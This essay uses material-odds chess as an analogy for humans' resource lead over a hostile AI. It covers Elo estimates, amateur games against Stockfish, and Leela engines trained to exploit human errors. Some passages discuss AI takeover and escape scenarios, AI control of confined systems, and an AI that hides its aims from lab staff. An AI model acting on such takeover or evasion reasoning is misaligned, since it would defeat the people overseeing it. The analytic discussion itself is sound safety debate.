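# Human control of resources as a material-odds handicap against advanced AI

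## Material odds in chess and the comparison with human control of AI

In chess, material odds are a handicap in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence compare this to the position humanity would be in if an AI more capable than any person turned against it. Humans now control the computers that AI systems run on, the electricity those computers need, the world's armed forces and most of the monitoring that might catch an AI misbehaving. This control corresponds to the weaker player's extra pieces, and the AI's greater intelligence to the stronger player's skill. Chess suits the comparison because players have long put numbers on both skill and material, and because anyone with a web browser can play a machine that no human can beat without a handicap.

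### How odds games work

Each side in an ordinary chess game begins with a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns, and tries to trap the opposing king. A player who gives "knight odds" removes one of her knights before the first move, and one who gives "queen odds" removes her queen, the most powerful piece. The rules are otherwise unchanged.

Players give material odds because chess involves almost no luck, so a much stronger player almost always wins an even game. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal recalls losing repeatedly as a child to a father who played in tournaments and could play blindfolded. When the father started without his queen, he could try his hardest and the child still had a chance.

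In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when people often played chess for money, masters gave material odds to tempt amateurs into betting. Players graded amateurs by the handicap they needed against a master, so a "rook player" was someone who needed the odds of a rook. The practice faded partly because the chess clock offered another handicap, less thinking time, and partly because players came to study the game as a search for the best move. From that point of view, a game that begins a knight down is lost. The odds-giver can win only if the opponent makes mistakes, which weaker players are expected to do. Odds games now have a new use, because even the best humans need a handicap to have a practical chance against a chess engine (a program that plays chess).

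On the rough scale that beginners learn, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has no point value because losing it ends the game. A full set totals 39 points, so the weaker player leads 39 to 30 at queen odds, or by 30%, and 39 to 36 at knight odds, or by about 8%. As titotal points out, the weaker player can make the lead matter more by trading pieces. If each side captures the other's knights and bishops, the lead at queen odds becomes 27 to 18, or 50%, and the stronger player has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

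The scale is only a guide, and it fits the late stages of a game better than the beginning. A rook starts in the corner behind its own pawns and does little until the board opens up, so its absence matters less at first than its value of 5 points implies. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on chess engines and written at length about handicaps, values a missing rook at only 4 points or slightly more, on a scale where a knight is worth about 3 and a queen about 8.

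### What a handicap is worth in rating points

Chess measures skill with the Elo rating, which rises and falls with a player's results and can be used to ask how much skill a missing knight makes up for. *Just how good are modern chess computers* says a street chess hustler might have a rating of 1800, while a master needs at least 2200. An ordinary grandmaster is rated around 2500. Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, has a rating of 2853 according to titotal, who gives an estimated 3549 for the engine Stockfish 14.

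The difference between two ratings, the rating gap, yields a prediction:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

The expected score counts a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/(1 + 10⁻¹) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, that could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. For equally rated players, the expected score is one half.

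An online conversion puts titotal's rating at about 1100, which is 1,753 points below Carlsen's and 2,449 below Stockfish's. For gaps this large, the formula gives titotal chances of roughly 1 in 24,000 against Carlsen and 1 in 1.3 million against Stockfish. Nobody has checked such numbers by playing millions of games, and titotal calls the estimates crude at this distance, but there is little doubt that the amateur should expect to lose.

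The Elo formula assumes equal material, so it no longer predicts the result when one player starts without a piece, but it can still be used to measure the handicap. The break-even rating is the rating of an opponent against whom the odds-giver scores 50%, and the handicap offsets the gap between that rating and the odds-giver's own. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman says that when he was rated about 2400, he thought he would break even with a student rated about 1800 in reasonably quick games at knight odds. By that estimate, the missing knight offset a gap of about 600 points. Without the handicap, the formula would give that student an expected score of about 3%.

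In the same passage, Kaufman says that a knight is worth more than 600 points between strong players and less between weak ones. When the weaker player is around the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, he puts the knight at about a thousand points. A player rated 1100 can perhaps give knight odds to one rated 900, and among average eight-year-olds he guesses that the extra knight is worth 50 points or so. Weak players lose pieces by accident, so they are less likely to keep a lead.

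Break-even ratings also depend on the conditions of play, and a rating means very little without a stated engine, handicap and time limit. More time to think helps the human, and websites' rating scales differ from the official one. titotal's ratings on the chess site Lichess were 1200 in very fast games and 1600 in slower ones, against the converted figure of 1100. When Kaufman estimated the strength of some odds-playing engines in March 2025, he therefore gave the Lichess blitz rating needed to break even with five minutes per player plus three seconds per move. A commenter copied his messages into the online discussion of titotal's essay, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*.

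### The amateur, the grandmaster and the extra queen

The chess comparison was first used to argue for pessimism about AI. According to titotal, Robert Miles, who makes popular videos on AI safety, likened humanity fighting an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work) to an amateur playing a grandmaster. Miles argued that working through the details of the fight was pointless because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of catastrophe from AI, makes a similar comparison in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He says he cannot predict exactly how a conflict with a smarter AI would go, for the same reason that he cannot predict exactly how an audience member would lose a chess game.

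The comparison is partly right. A spectator who knows only the two players' ratings can name the probable winner without foreseeing a single move, and anyone who asks the pessimist to describe the AI's winning plan in advance is asking for something nobody could provide in chess either. But the forecast is justified by ratings alone only if the players start with equal material, and neither version of the comparison states that assumption.

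Miles has also made the underlying argument without chess. Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, asked him in 2025 for his most likely catastrophe. Miles replied that if very capable systems can solve a wide range of problems, including social ones, and they want something, then "probably the world ends up with them getting that thing". In the scenario leading up to this, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, the people who think they are supervising can no longer follow it, and a great deal of computing power is ready for any new kind of system that emerges. Humans would therefore have given up much of their lead before any open conflict. This differs from the argument titotal attributes to Miles and others, that the imbalance of resources doesn't matter because a clever enough opponent would overcome it.

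titotal disputes the assumption that the two sides have equal material. With an extra queen, an amateur can beat a grandmaster or even Stockfish, and titotal beat Stockfish this way in nine games out of ten. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might have a huge advantage in intelligence while they had a huge advantage in resources. The reasoning that makes human defeat seem obvious would also make a Stockfish victory at queen odds seem obvious, yet Stockfish lost most of those games. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI that humans could control might, with enough resources, defeat a more intelligent one that they could not.

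Another essay, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, reaches a similar conclusion by calculation, using AlphaZero, the chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. It puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3500 and assumes that a pawn is worth about 200 rating points. Losing the queen would then lower AlphaZero's rating by some 2,000 points to about 1500, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would beat it easily. The assumption that a pawn is worth a fixed number of rating points is weak. Kaufman's examples show that the number varies with the strength of the players, and engines trained specifically for odds games have since played far above 1500 without a queen. The essay's broader point, that superintelligence is not omnipotence, does not depend on the rating estimate.

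A smaller version of the comparison concerns AI control, which means limiting what an untrusted AI can do so that it cannot cause a disaster even if it tries. Supporters of control want to confine AIs that do research and have them work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a study of games against an engine trained to play with pieces missing, suggests that odds chess "could be a tiny analogue of this situation". The missing pieces here represent disadvantages that supporters of control expect a confined AI to have, rather than armies: less opportunity for long chains of private reasoning, less information about the measures against it, and little chance to practise, since an AI that people catch in one attempt may not get another.

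### Some lead, and the lead humanity has

These exchanges tend to run two claims together, and it is worth writing them out.

1. The existence claim: for any given AI, some lead in resources would be large enough for humans to beat it.
2. The sufficiency claim: the lead that humans have is large enough to beat the AI that they will in fact face.

According to titotal, there will always be some imbalance too great for any intelligence to overcome. The games against Stockfish illustrate this existence claim, which is trivially true in chess because a lone king cannot deliver checkmate, however skilled the player. The claim is nearly as certain in the real world, since an AI on a single machine, with no network connection and with people ready to cut the power at the first sign of trouble, has very few resources.

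The sufficiency claim does not follow. Establishing it requires knowing how much more capable the AI is, how large a lead offsets that difference, and how much of their lead humans could use once the contest began. titotal acknowledges that the experiment reveals very little about what would correspond to a queen in a fight with a real AGI. It would have to be far more than 30% more people, since generals have often won while badly outnumbered. Secrets, new technology and betrayal, all absent from chess, would favour the cleverer side. In humans' favour, titotal argues that the AI would still depend on them for electricity and servers, and would face the combined militaries of the world.

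Most objections to titotal's essay also concern sufficiency. One reader replies that a superintelligence would hide the fight from people until it had secured victory, so the armies would never come into play. A commenter in *When do brains beat brawn in chess* compares humans in the real world to a four-year-old who is playing a third game of chess and keeps forgetting half the rules. If that is right, humans may need an enormous lead. Another answers that great uncertainty reduces the advantage of intelligence in a single contest, much as a far better meteorologist can hardly beat anyone at forecasting the weather a year ahead. None of these objections has to deny that some lead would be enough.

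The answer also depends on how capable the AI is. The LessWrong curator who featured titotal's essay observed that even if a vastly superhuman AI could win from an extreme disadvantage, some advantage might still let humans beat an AI whose powers were only beginning to develop. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* mostly agrees with supporters of control about whether an AI near human level could escape, yet expects control to fail. It argues that telling good research from research that merely looks good takes a great deal of human labour, and that when the confined AI fails to solve the problem, its developers will train a cleverer one and give it more tools. A commenter on the post describes control as a stopgap for a fairly narrow range of roughly human capabilities. A sufficient lead may therefore become insufficient as AI improves, even if humans give up none of it.

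One critic in the LessWrong discussion thinks chess can contribute almost nothing to settling this, because the material an amateur needs against Stockfish "tells us basically nothing about what the threshold is" for humans against an AGI. The critic seems right about the size of the threshold. Another participant accepts the experiment's flaws but still counts it as some evidence, because he would have somewhat changed his mind about how far intelligence can make up for missing resources if Stockfish had kept winning from an overwhelming material disadvantage.

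## First estimates from ordinary engines playing a piece down

Until late 2023, people who wanted to estimate how much skill a missing piece offsets had only ordinary chess engines, which are built and tuned for games with equal material. The estimates came from a calculation in one essay, matches played by several grandmasters, and dozens of games titotal played against Stockfish. They differ by hundreds of rating points, and most made the human's position look safer than it was.

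### A fixed price for each pawn

*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero would play at a rating of around 1500 without its queen, though nobody played games to test this. The essay starts from a rating of 3500 and subtracts about 200 points per pawn, a figure it takes from Larry Kaufman. Its result requires the queen to be worth ten pawns. With the beginner's value of nine, the rating would be 1700, and with Kaufman's value of eight, 1900. The choice makes little difference against a grandmaster rated 2500, who should score about 97% against a 1900 player and 99.7% against a 1500 player under the Elo formula.

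Matches at smaller handicaps can be used to check these estimates. Many of them involved Komodo, an engine Kaufman helped write. In 2015 Komodo beat strong grandmasters without losing a game, either starting a pawn down or giving up a rook while the opponent gave up a knight. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, played it in 2016 at four different small handicaps, including a free pawn and four free moves. He drew three games and lost the last. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, another elite grandmaster, did worse in 2018. He won one game, drew one and lost four, at handicaps that included two pawns.

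At knight odds the results went the other way. In all of these matches each player had 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move:

| Date | Grandmaster | Engine | Score (grandmaster first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | 5–1 |
| July 2021 | Anthony Wirig | Komodo Dragon | 6–3 |
| January 2022 | Eugene Perelshteyn | Komodo Dragon | 4–2 |
| January 2022 | Ben Finegold | Komodo Dragon | 4–2 |

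Together the grandmasters scored 19 points out of 27, or 70%. At 200 points per pawn, removing a knight should lower an engine's rating by about 600 points. If the engine is rated 3500 with all its pieces, it would play at 2900 without the knight, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should score about 9% against it. A 70% score instead corresponds to a rating lead of about 150 points, so the knight offset roughly 1,150 points. This estimate is rough because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines and may not be on the same scale as human ratings. Still, 200 points per pawn was clearly too low for a grandmaster, and it underestimated the human's chances. Someone who corrected this error in 2022 would have become even more confident that a grandmaster with an extra queen could not lose.

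### titotal's games against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal tried something similar with a much weaker human. For each handicap, titotal deleted pieces in Lichess's board editor and then chose the strongest computer opponent, which titotal described as Stockfish 14 at full strength, searching 22 moves deep with one second to calculate. titotal also won easily at queen odds against the site's analysis engine, which searches deeper and for longer.

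| Odds | Lead in points | Games | titotal's results | "Equivalent" rating claimed | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 39 to 30 | 10 | 9 wins, 1 loss | about 3900 | 3931 |
| Two bishops | 39 to 33 | 4 | 2 wins, 2 losses | about 3549 | 3549 |
| Rook | 39 to 34 | about 50 | 1 win, 1 draw, the rest lost | about 2750 | 2873 |
| Knight | 39 to 36 | a few | all lost | none | none |

Before giving the results, titotal invited readers to guess them. One reader put titotal's chances at 1% with queen odds, 0.2% with two bishops and 0.1% with a rook. Titotal did far better than that at all three handicaps.

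The claimed ratings come from running the Elo formula backwards. With equal material, titotal had a nominal chance of 1 in 1.3 million. Nine wins in ten games are odds of 9 to 1, so the extra queen multiplied titotal's odds of winning by about 12 million, or seven orders of magnitude. To turn a score s into a rating gap, the formula becomes:

gap = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A score of 90% gives a rating gap of 382 points, which added to Stockfish's 3549 makes 3931. A score of 50% gives no gap. For the rook, titotal's win rate of 2% puts the player 676 points below Stockfish, at about 2870. The published figure of 2750 corresponds to a score nearer 1%. Counting the draw as half a point raises the score to 3% and the rating to about 2945.

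These estimates are imprecise. Two wins in four games give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 93% for the true score, so the two-bishop rating could be anywhere from roughly 3100 to 4000. In the rook games, titotal stopped soon after the first win, which tends to inflate the win rate. An "equivalent" rating of about 3900 means that titotal, with an extra queen, scored as well against Stockfish as a player with that rating would be expected to score with equal material. It doesn't measure how well titotal played. Kaufman puts perfect play at around 4000, and an amateur with an extra queen doesn't play almost perfectly. The rating describes results against Stockfish and may not carry over to other opponents.

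### Safe moves, exchanges and the rook in the corner

titotal won by playing cautiously. Before each move, titotal looked for unprotected pieces, for forks (one piece attacking two at once) and for pins (a piece that cannot move without exposing a more valuable one behind it), and avoided anything ambitious. The other half of the method was to exchange pieces at every opportunity. Stockfish still set traps that worked, and sometimes won several pawns or a whole piece, but after enough exchanges it had too few pieces left to make up the deficit. titotal's one defeat at queen odds came from carelessly losing the extra queen.

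Using the same method, titotal scored only 3% with an extra rook, compared with about 50% with two extra bishops. The beginner's scale doesn't explain such a large gap, since it values a rook at only one point less than two bishops. Kaufman's values for missing pieces at the start of a game explain most of it. He values a missing bishop at about 3.5 pawns, so two missing bishops are a handicap of about 7 pawns, nearly as large as a missing queen, while a missing rook is a handicap only a little over half as large.

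With the spare rook stuck in its corner, titotal was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish with equal material. By the time enough pieces had come off for the rook to be useful, the engine had usually won back most of its deficit. In one game titotal was still a pawn up with a rook against a knight, nominally a three-point lead, and saw that Stockfish was threatening to fork king and rook with its knight. titotal moved the rook away, but Stockfish gave check with the knight and drove the king onto a square where a bishop could attack king and rook together. Only one rook move would have kept the advantage. titotal's single win came after an opening that allowed most of the pieces to be traded evenly, leaving each side with one knight and titotal two pawns ahead.

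An advantage that someone cannot use until late in a contest may be gone by then. For an amateur against Stockfish, a five-point advantage of a rook was worth far less than a six-point advantage of two bishops, a difference that counting material at the start would not have predicted.

### Knowing how to use an extra piece

How much an extra piece helps also depends on who has it. On Kaufman's sliding scale, an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, 400 to a player rated 1400, 300 to one rated 1100 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. A master knows to keep the knight, exchange the other pieces and win the ending.

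titotal uses this to explain why a strong father could win without his queen against a child, while Stockfish could not do so against the adult that the child became. The father was far weaker than Stockfish, but the child did not yet know how to use an extra queen. In a conflict with an AI, by the same reasoning, the value of humanity's resources would depend on how competently people used them.

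titotal's own results also look strange on Kaufman's scale. In 2024 Kaufman published a fuller table, based on Chess.com ratings in games of ten minutes plus ten seconds per move. According to the table, an extra queen makes a player rated about 1100 even with an opponent rated 1800, and a player rated 1600 even with one rated 3333. titotal's ratings ran from 1100 to 1600 depending on the scale, and none was a Chess.com rating, so the table does not apply exactly. But even a player rated 1600 with an extra queen should have lost more often than not to an engine rated 3549, and titotal won nine games in ten. Either Kaufman greatly undervalues an extra queen for amateurs, or Stockfish without a queen played far below its rating.

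Experiments between engines alone do not settle the matter. In *Allowing Differently Strong Chess Players to Play at An Equal Level* (April 2022), Hintze played Stockfish 11 against itself, using 20 search depths to represent levels of skill. Hintze combined each depth with 21 starting sets of pieces, from a full set down to one without a queen, bishop and knight. Each of the 420 combinations played every other 18 times, from shuffled starting positions that made memorised openings useless.

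The number of rating points lost with a missing piece again varied with the player's strength, but the pattern differed from Kaufman's. Versions of middling strength lost the fewest points, and shallow versions lost more than deep ones, whereas on Kaufman's scale a missing piece matters least among weak players. Hintze suggests that deep versions lost fewer points than shallow ones partly because they drew more games. Another likely reason for the pattern is that even the shallowest version, rated about 1600, always played the best move it could find at its depth and did not give pieces away through inattention, as the beginners at the bottom of Kaufman's scale do. Removing a bishop and a pawn lowered Stockfish's rating more than removing a rook, which surprised Hintze but agrees with Kaufman's values for the start of the game, where the bishop and pawn total about 4.5 and the rook is worth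 about 4.

The exact ratings in this study deserve little weight. The initial ratings ran from about −2500 to 5000, and Hintze converted them to a realistic scale with a seventh-degree polynomial fitted to only the twenty versions that had all their pieces. The preprint had not gone through peer review. Hintze also warns that no engine plays like a human and calls the results a "well-informed hypothesis".

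### The objections of 2023

Readers of titotal's essay on the forum LessWrong quickly gave reasons to think that Stockfish had played below its ability. The two most important came from the commenters gwern and lc.

gwern's complaint was that nobody had prepared the engine for the game. Stockfish's developers test and tune it on chess with equal material, and as far as gwern knew they spent little or no effort on games in which it begins without a queen. The human could play more or less normally, and so gained more than the piece. gwern compared this with DeepMind's study of alternative chess rules with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch for each set of rules, including one that merely banned castling in the first ten moves.

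Another commenter thought gwern exaggerated how strange these positions were, because players can lose a queen in ordinary chess too, and Stockfish has to evaluate many bad positions when searching ahead that it would never choose to enter. gwern replied that a strong engine would never lose its queen in the opening with nearly everything else still in place, so it had long since lost whatever it once learned from such positions. Neither had evidence about how much this unfamiliarity harmed Stockfish's play.

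lc thought the engine had a worse defect. Stockfish uses equilibrium play: it chooses each move on the assumption that the opponent will find the best reply. With equal material this works very well. A queen down, every move loses against best replies, so the engine tends to pick whichever loses most slowly. It makes no allowance for an opponent rated 1200, who might well go wrong in a complicated position that a perfect player would win at once. lc compared it to an AI that is trying to take over but never sends a laboratory the design it needs built, because it assumes that the staff are as clever as itself and would see what the design was for.

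A third commenter had seen the problem in endings they were winning but did not know how to finish. Stockfish would often move its king to the far side of the board to delay checkmate as long as possible. The king was then too far away to help the defence, which made the win easy.

Strong humans play these positions differently from engines. After the rook games, titotal remarked that a grandmaster might do better than the engine by choosing traps that suit the opponent. Readers pointed to the grandmaster Aman Hambleton, who reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn in the first few moves of every game, and to Nakamura, who reached 2500 in a similar series. Their handicap was a little smaller than queen odds, since Hambleton got a pawn back and usually drew the opponent's king into the open, and short time limits helped them both. But neither man could hold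 his own against Stockfish in an even game, and both did far better than Stockfish without a queen, against much stronger opponents than titotal. This is good evidence that an engine's rating in ordinary chess is a poor guide to how well it plays a piece down.

gwern concluded that experiments like titotal's give only lower bounds. The games show that a machine can score at least 10% against this particular amateur without its queen, since Stockfish did. They do not show that a better-prepared machine would be held to anything like that score. titotal, however, wanted to show that enough extra material defeats even a much cleverer opponent, and for a queen in particular that requires an upper limit on what any machine could achieve. Losses by an engine that nobody had designed for the task cannot supply one.

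Both commenters also proposed ways to build a better engine. lc suggested training a model on the huge online archives of human games to predict a player's next move from the player's rating, the time control and the game so far. An engine could then judge its candidate moves by the replies this player was likely to make. lc expected the result to be far better than any existing program at exposing human weaknesses, and wondered what odds it could give the best masters. gwern suggested training Stockfish directly against a mixture of opponents, so that it learned to infer an opponent's strength from the board position.

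Neither of them pointed to an engine that already did this or predicted how large a handicap one could overcome. But their proposals implied a testable prediction that a program built for odds games would beat players who easily beat Stockfish at those odds. That November, the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero began offering knight-odds games to anyone on Lichess.

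## How engines trained for odds games win without the missing piece

The bot that began offering knight odds in November 2023 ran an ordinary Leela network with one unusual setting. Over the next two years, volunteers retrained the network on odds games and changed how the engine searches. These changes moved it from equilibrium play towards exploitative play, which means choosing moves based on the errors that the kind of opponent it faces is likely to make.

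### Choosing between losing moves

Cohen points out in *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess* that a chess position has only three objective values: win, draw and loss. One move is objectively better than another only if the two lead to different values. An engine strong enough to calculate to the end of the game would have no basis for ranking losing moves. Real engines can't calculate that far, so they estimate how bad each resulting position is. This is why Stockfish tends to pick the slowest loss, as lc complained.

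Suppose the engine is a knight down against a club player and has two candidate moves. A quiet move exchanges queens and leaves the engine the equivalent of three pawns behind. The club player then wins nine times in ten and draws the other. A sharp move gives up another pawn to attack the king. The club player finds the only winning reply six times in ten and otherwise loses.

expected score of the quiet move = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

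expected score of the sharp move = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Both moves score 0 against perfect replies, and an ordinary engine picks the quiet one because three pawns down looks better than four. Against this opponent, the quiet move's expected score is only one-eighth of the other move's.

The same gamble could be a mistake in a level position. If the quiet move led to a certain draw, it would score 0.5, and the sharp move would not be worth the risk. An engine in a lost position has no certain draw to give up, so it risks very little by gambling.

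Exploitative play can itself be exploited, which Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. Equilibrium play means picking each option at random with equal probability. No opponent can do better than break even against it in the long run, but it also only breaks even against someone who always throws rock. Always throwing paper beats that opponent until they notice and switch to scissors.

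### The contempt setting

Leela's two main parts are a neural network and a search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move, together called the policy, along with the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations, adding one position, or node, at a time.

The contempt setting, which Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) introduced, adjusts the win, draw and loss chances to the ratings of the two players. In *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that the user is in effect telling Leela that its opponent is 400 points weaker and asking for the opening ideas that give the best winning chances. A position that is hopeless against an equally strong engine may still offer real chances against a much weaker one, so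 the adjusted numbers help the search distinguish such positions from those that are hopeless against either.

Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) reports that the first public bot used simulated ratings of 3300 for Leela and 2800 for the human, a contempt of 500. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that the setting changes only the estimated results. The search still finds tactics well beyond the simulated rating, so treating the opponent as a 2800 player does not make Leela play at that level. The ratings were also not literal, since users of the first version had to enter 2750 and 2550 to simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player.

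Contempt doesn't affect the policy, so the search still begins with the moves an ordinary engine would consider. The setting changes the choice of move only as the search goes deeper, and the Leela Chess Zero project recommends searching at least 10,000 nodes per move.

Contempt also seems to have worked more by keeping the game complicated than by modeling the opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* reports that the best settings for larger handicaps differed little from those for a knight. One would expect the best contempt value to be much larger at queen odds, because a fair opponent there is much weaker than at knight odds. The developers concluded that the main goal was to play a reasonable opening and avoid forced exchanges, however many pieces were missing.

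### Networks trained against imitation humans

A rating difference doesn't show which mistakes people make. For that information, the project used networks that imitate human players, starting with Maia, an engine from researchers at the University of Toronto, Cornell and Microsoft Research. Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess* explains that Maia was trained to predict the move a human would play, whereas most engines look for the best move. Maia therefore makes many of the mistakes that people make.

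The original Maia had nine versions, each for a different skill level. In one position, they predicted that players stop choosing a tempting but wrong pawn move at a rating of about 1500. When someone makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time, according to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. The first Maia paper appeared in 2020, so much of the move-predictor that lc proposed on LessWrong in 2023 already existed.

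In 2024, members of the Leela project began to fine-tune networks that already played well by training them further on odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the knight-odds version. In the training games, Leela played a knight down, with contempt switched on, against an engine that imitated strong human play.

The developers gave more detail in December 2025, in a forum thread that Kaufman started. The human-like side used the networks Maia 1900, Maia 2200, Elite 1 and Elite 2, and later some that project members made. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explained in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two sides must never switch colours. The network then learns to play odds chess with one colour and to play like a human with the other, so the search "can look for moves that humans likely miss".

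The first of these networks needed about 100,000 games, and later ones needed 400,000 or more. AlphaZero, which started from scratch, trained on 44 million. Kaufman thinks training an odds network from scratch would take millions of games and might eventually produce a stronger one.

Unlike contempt, fine-tuning changes the policy, so the search starts with moves that suit an odds game and needs fewer nodes to find a reasonable one. According to Leela Chess Zero, the bot no longer had to rely on contempt once it had a dedicated piece-odds network, and it played better at large handicaps, especially with several pieces missing. Kaufman calls the fine-tuned networks "much stronger" than Leela with contempt alone.

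### Limiting the simulated opponent

Letting an engine with an odds network calculate more improved its results up to a point, but beyond that it began to play like an ordinary engine and its results got worse. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) puts the best limit at about 800 nodes per move for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

The cause lies in how Leela searches. At each position s in the search, it explores the move a with the highest total of two terms:

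Q(s,a) + c × P(s,a) × √(visits to all moves from s) / (1 + visits to a)

Q is the average result of the positions reached through that move, from the point of view of the side to play. P is the network's policy, and c is a constant. The second term is large for moves with a high P that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search visits them. The choice of move therefore depends more on the first term as the search goes on.

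The search uses this rule for both players. At first, the simulated opponent's replies follow the network's prediction of what a human would play. As visits accumulate, they shift towards the best reply Leela can find. With enough calculation, the simulated human plays like Leela, so every trap seems to fail.

Joshi's algorithm, search-contempt, stops this from happening. It works as follows:

1. When it is the engine's turn in the simulated game, the search follows the ordinary rule.
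2. When it is the opponent's turn, the search also follows the ordinary rule until that position has received a fixed number of visits, N.
3. The search then freezes the share of visits that each reply has received. From then on it picks the opponent's replies at random in those proportions, even if deeper calculation shows that some of them are terrible.

With N set to infinity, search-contempt is the same as the ordinary search. *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero*, amjshl's notes accompanying the code, interprets N as the maximum number of nodes the opponent can search. N should be larger against a stronger opponent, and the notes suggest 28 for queen odds.

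Suppose Leela is considering a trap and the opponent has three plausible replies. The first refutes the trap and the other two fall into it. After 28 visits, the search has tried them 14, 10 and 4 times. Search-contempt keeps those proportions however long the search continues, so half the simulated opponents fall into the trap and Leela's expected score from it stays at (10 + 4)/28, or 0.5. Under the ordinary rule, nearly all further visits would go to the first reply, the estimate would fall towards 0, and Leela would drop the trap.

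Joshi compared the two searches at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Nodes per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With the ordinary search, the engine won less often at 20,000 nodes than at 800, but with search-contempt it kept improving. Treating the win percentages as expected scores gives a difference of about 160 rating points at 800 nodes and about 370 between the two searches' best results. Joshi does not identify the opponent or give the number of games, so the 370-point figure in particular may not carry over to people. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 points against humans online.

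The paper also reports a gain of 70 points in ordinary chess, but the opponent was an engine that Joshi had weakened with extra randomness. Engines that learn by playing themselves need varied games, and developers usually get variety by making them choose some moves at random, which weakens their play. Joshi set N to 5 and used less randomness, which produced a similar mix of wins, draws and losses. This version beat the more random one by 37 wins to 17, with 46 draws. A hundred games leave a wide margin of error, roughly 20 to 120 points, and the result doesn't show that search-contempt would help Leela in a serious game against Stockfish.

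Underestimating the opponent can lead to awful moves. In one of Joshi's self-play games, White pushed a pawn in a level position because a five-node search rated the result as very slightly favourable, when in fact the push left Black winning.

The public bots had the same problem. A regular opponent complained in April 2025 that the queen-odds bot sometimes blundered in a single move, even straight out of the opening. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, thought this was probably because the search allowed the opponent only 40 nodes. He explained that the engine has to assume its opponent plays at a rather low level in order to win without a queen.

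Mcgowan later split the search between ordinary calculation, which catches most of these blunders, and the frozen replies. The share given to the frozen replies grows as the search continues. As of December 2025, Mcgowan reported that the search still refuted its own tricks and stopped trying them if it ran long enough.

### How the engine plays from behind

Cohen, a self-described decent player who struggles to beat Leela even with two extra rooks, compares its style to a street hustler's. Its most consistent habit is avoiding exchanges. In one example from Lichess, a human offers to trade knights and Leela retreats, although this makes its position objectively worse. A player of Leela's strength would probably punish the retreat, but a human often can't.

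Leela does not refuse every trade. *GM David Navara* (Sadler, 2024), an account of the grandmaster's match against the contempt version, includes an earlier game in which Leela deliberately exchanged bishops and later offered to exchange a minor piece for an active knight. Each exchange would leave the opponent's pieces less active, and Leela's pawns then took away their remaining squares. Sadler thinks that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension. Leela will often give up another pawn or two to maintain that tension, even though it is already behind.

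The engine also tends to choose pawn structures that people rarely see, where their experience helps little, and it often blocks the position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which masters played a bot that gave up its queen for a knight. The bot often aimed for closed positions in which the human could not make progress without returning some of the extra material. Humans who beat it needed more than 70 moves on average, and many players failed to win endings in which they were still a piece ahead.

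In an extreme case from the queen-odds thread, a forum member with one minute for the whole game reached an ending with a knight and bishop against Leela's bishop, with the pawns locked together. For the next 150 moves, Leela moved only its king, its bishop and, four times, a pawn, and the game ended in a draw.

Leela also accepts draws much earlier. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, and participants in the 2026 challenge found that Leela would generally allow this while it was still far behind. This is sensible if Leela's expected score from playing on is less than half a point. A cautious human can therefore often avoid losing, but draws were little use in that challenge because the prize required a winning score.

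A well-prepared opponent can exploit the bot's habits. Navara played through more than 250 of its games before their match. His rules were to keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position quiet, avoid weaknesses and watch the clock, and he won convincingly. Another player, writing on Lichess, instead steered the knight-odds bot into sharp openings from old books. Its strategy is risky in those openings, and a patient human can find a winning variation by trial and error.

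### Familiar positions or human mistakes

Leela's developers addressed both weaknesses that gwern and lc had seen in Stockfish, its lack of practice and its assumption that opponents would reply perfectly, but they did so largely at the same time.

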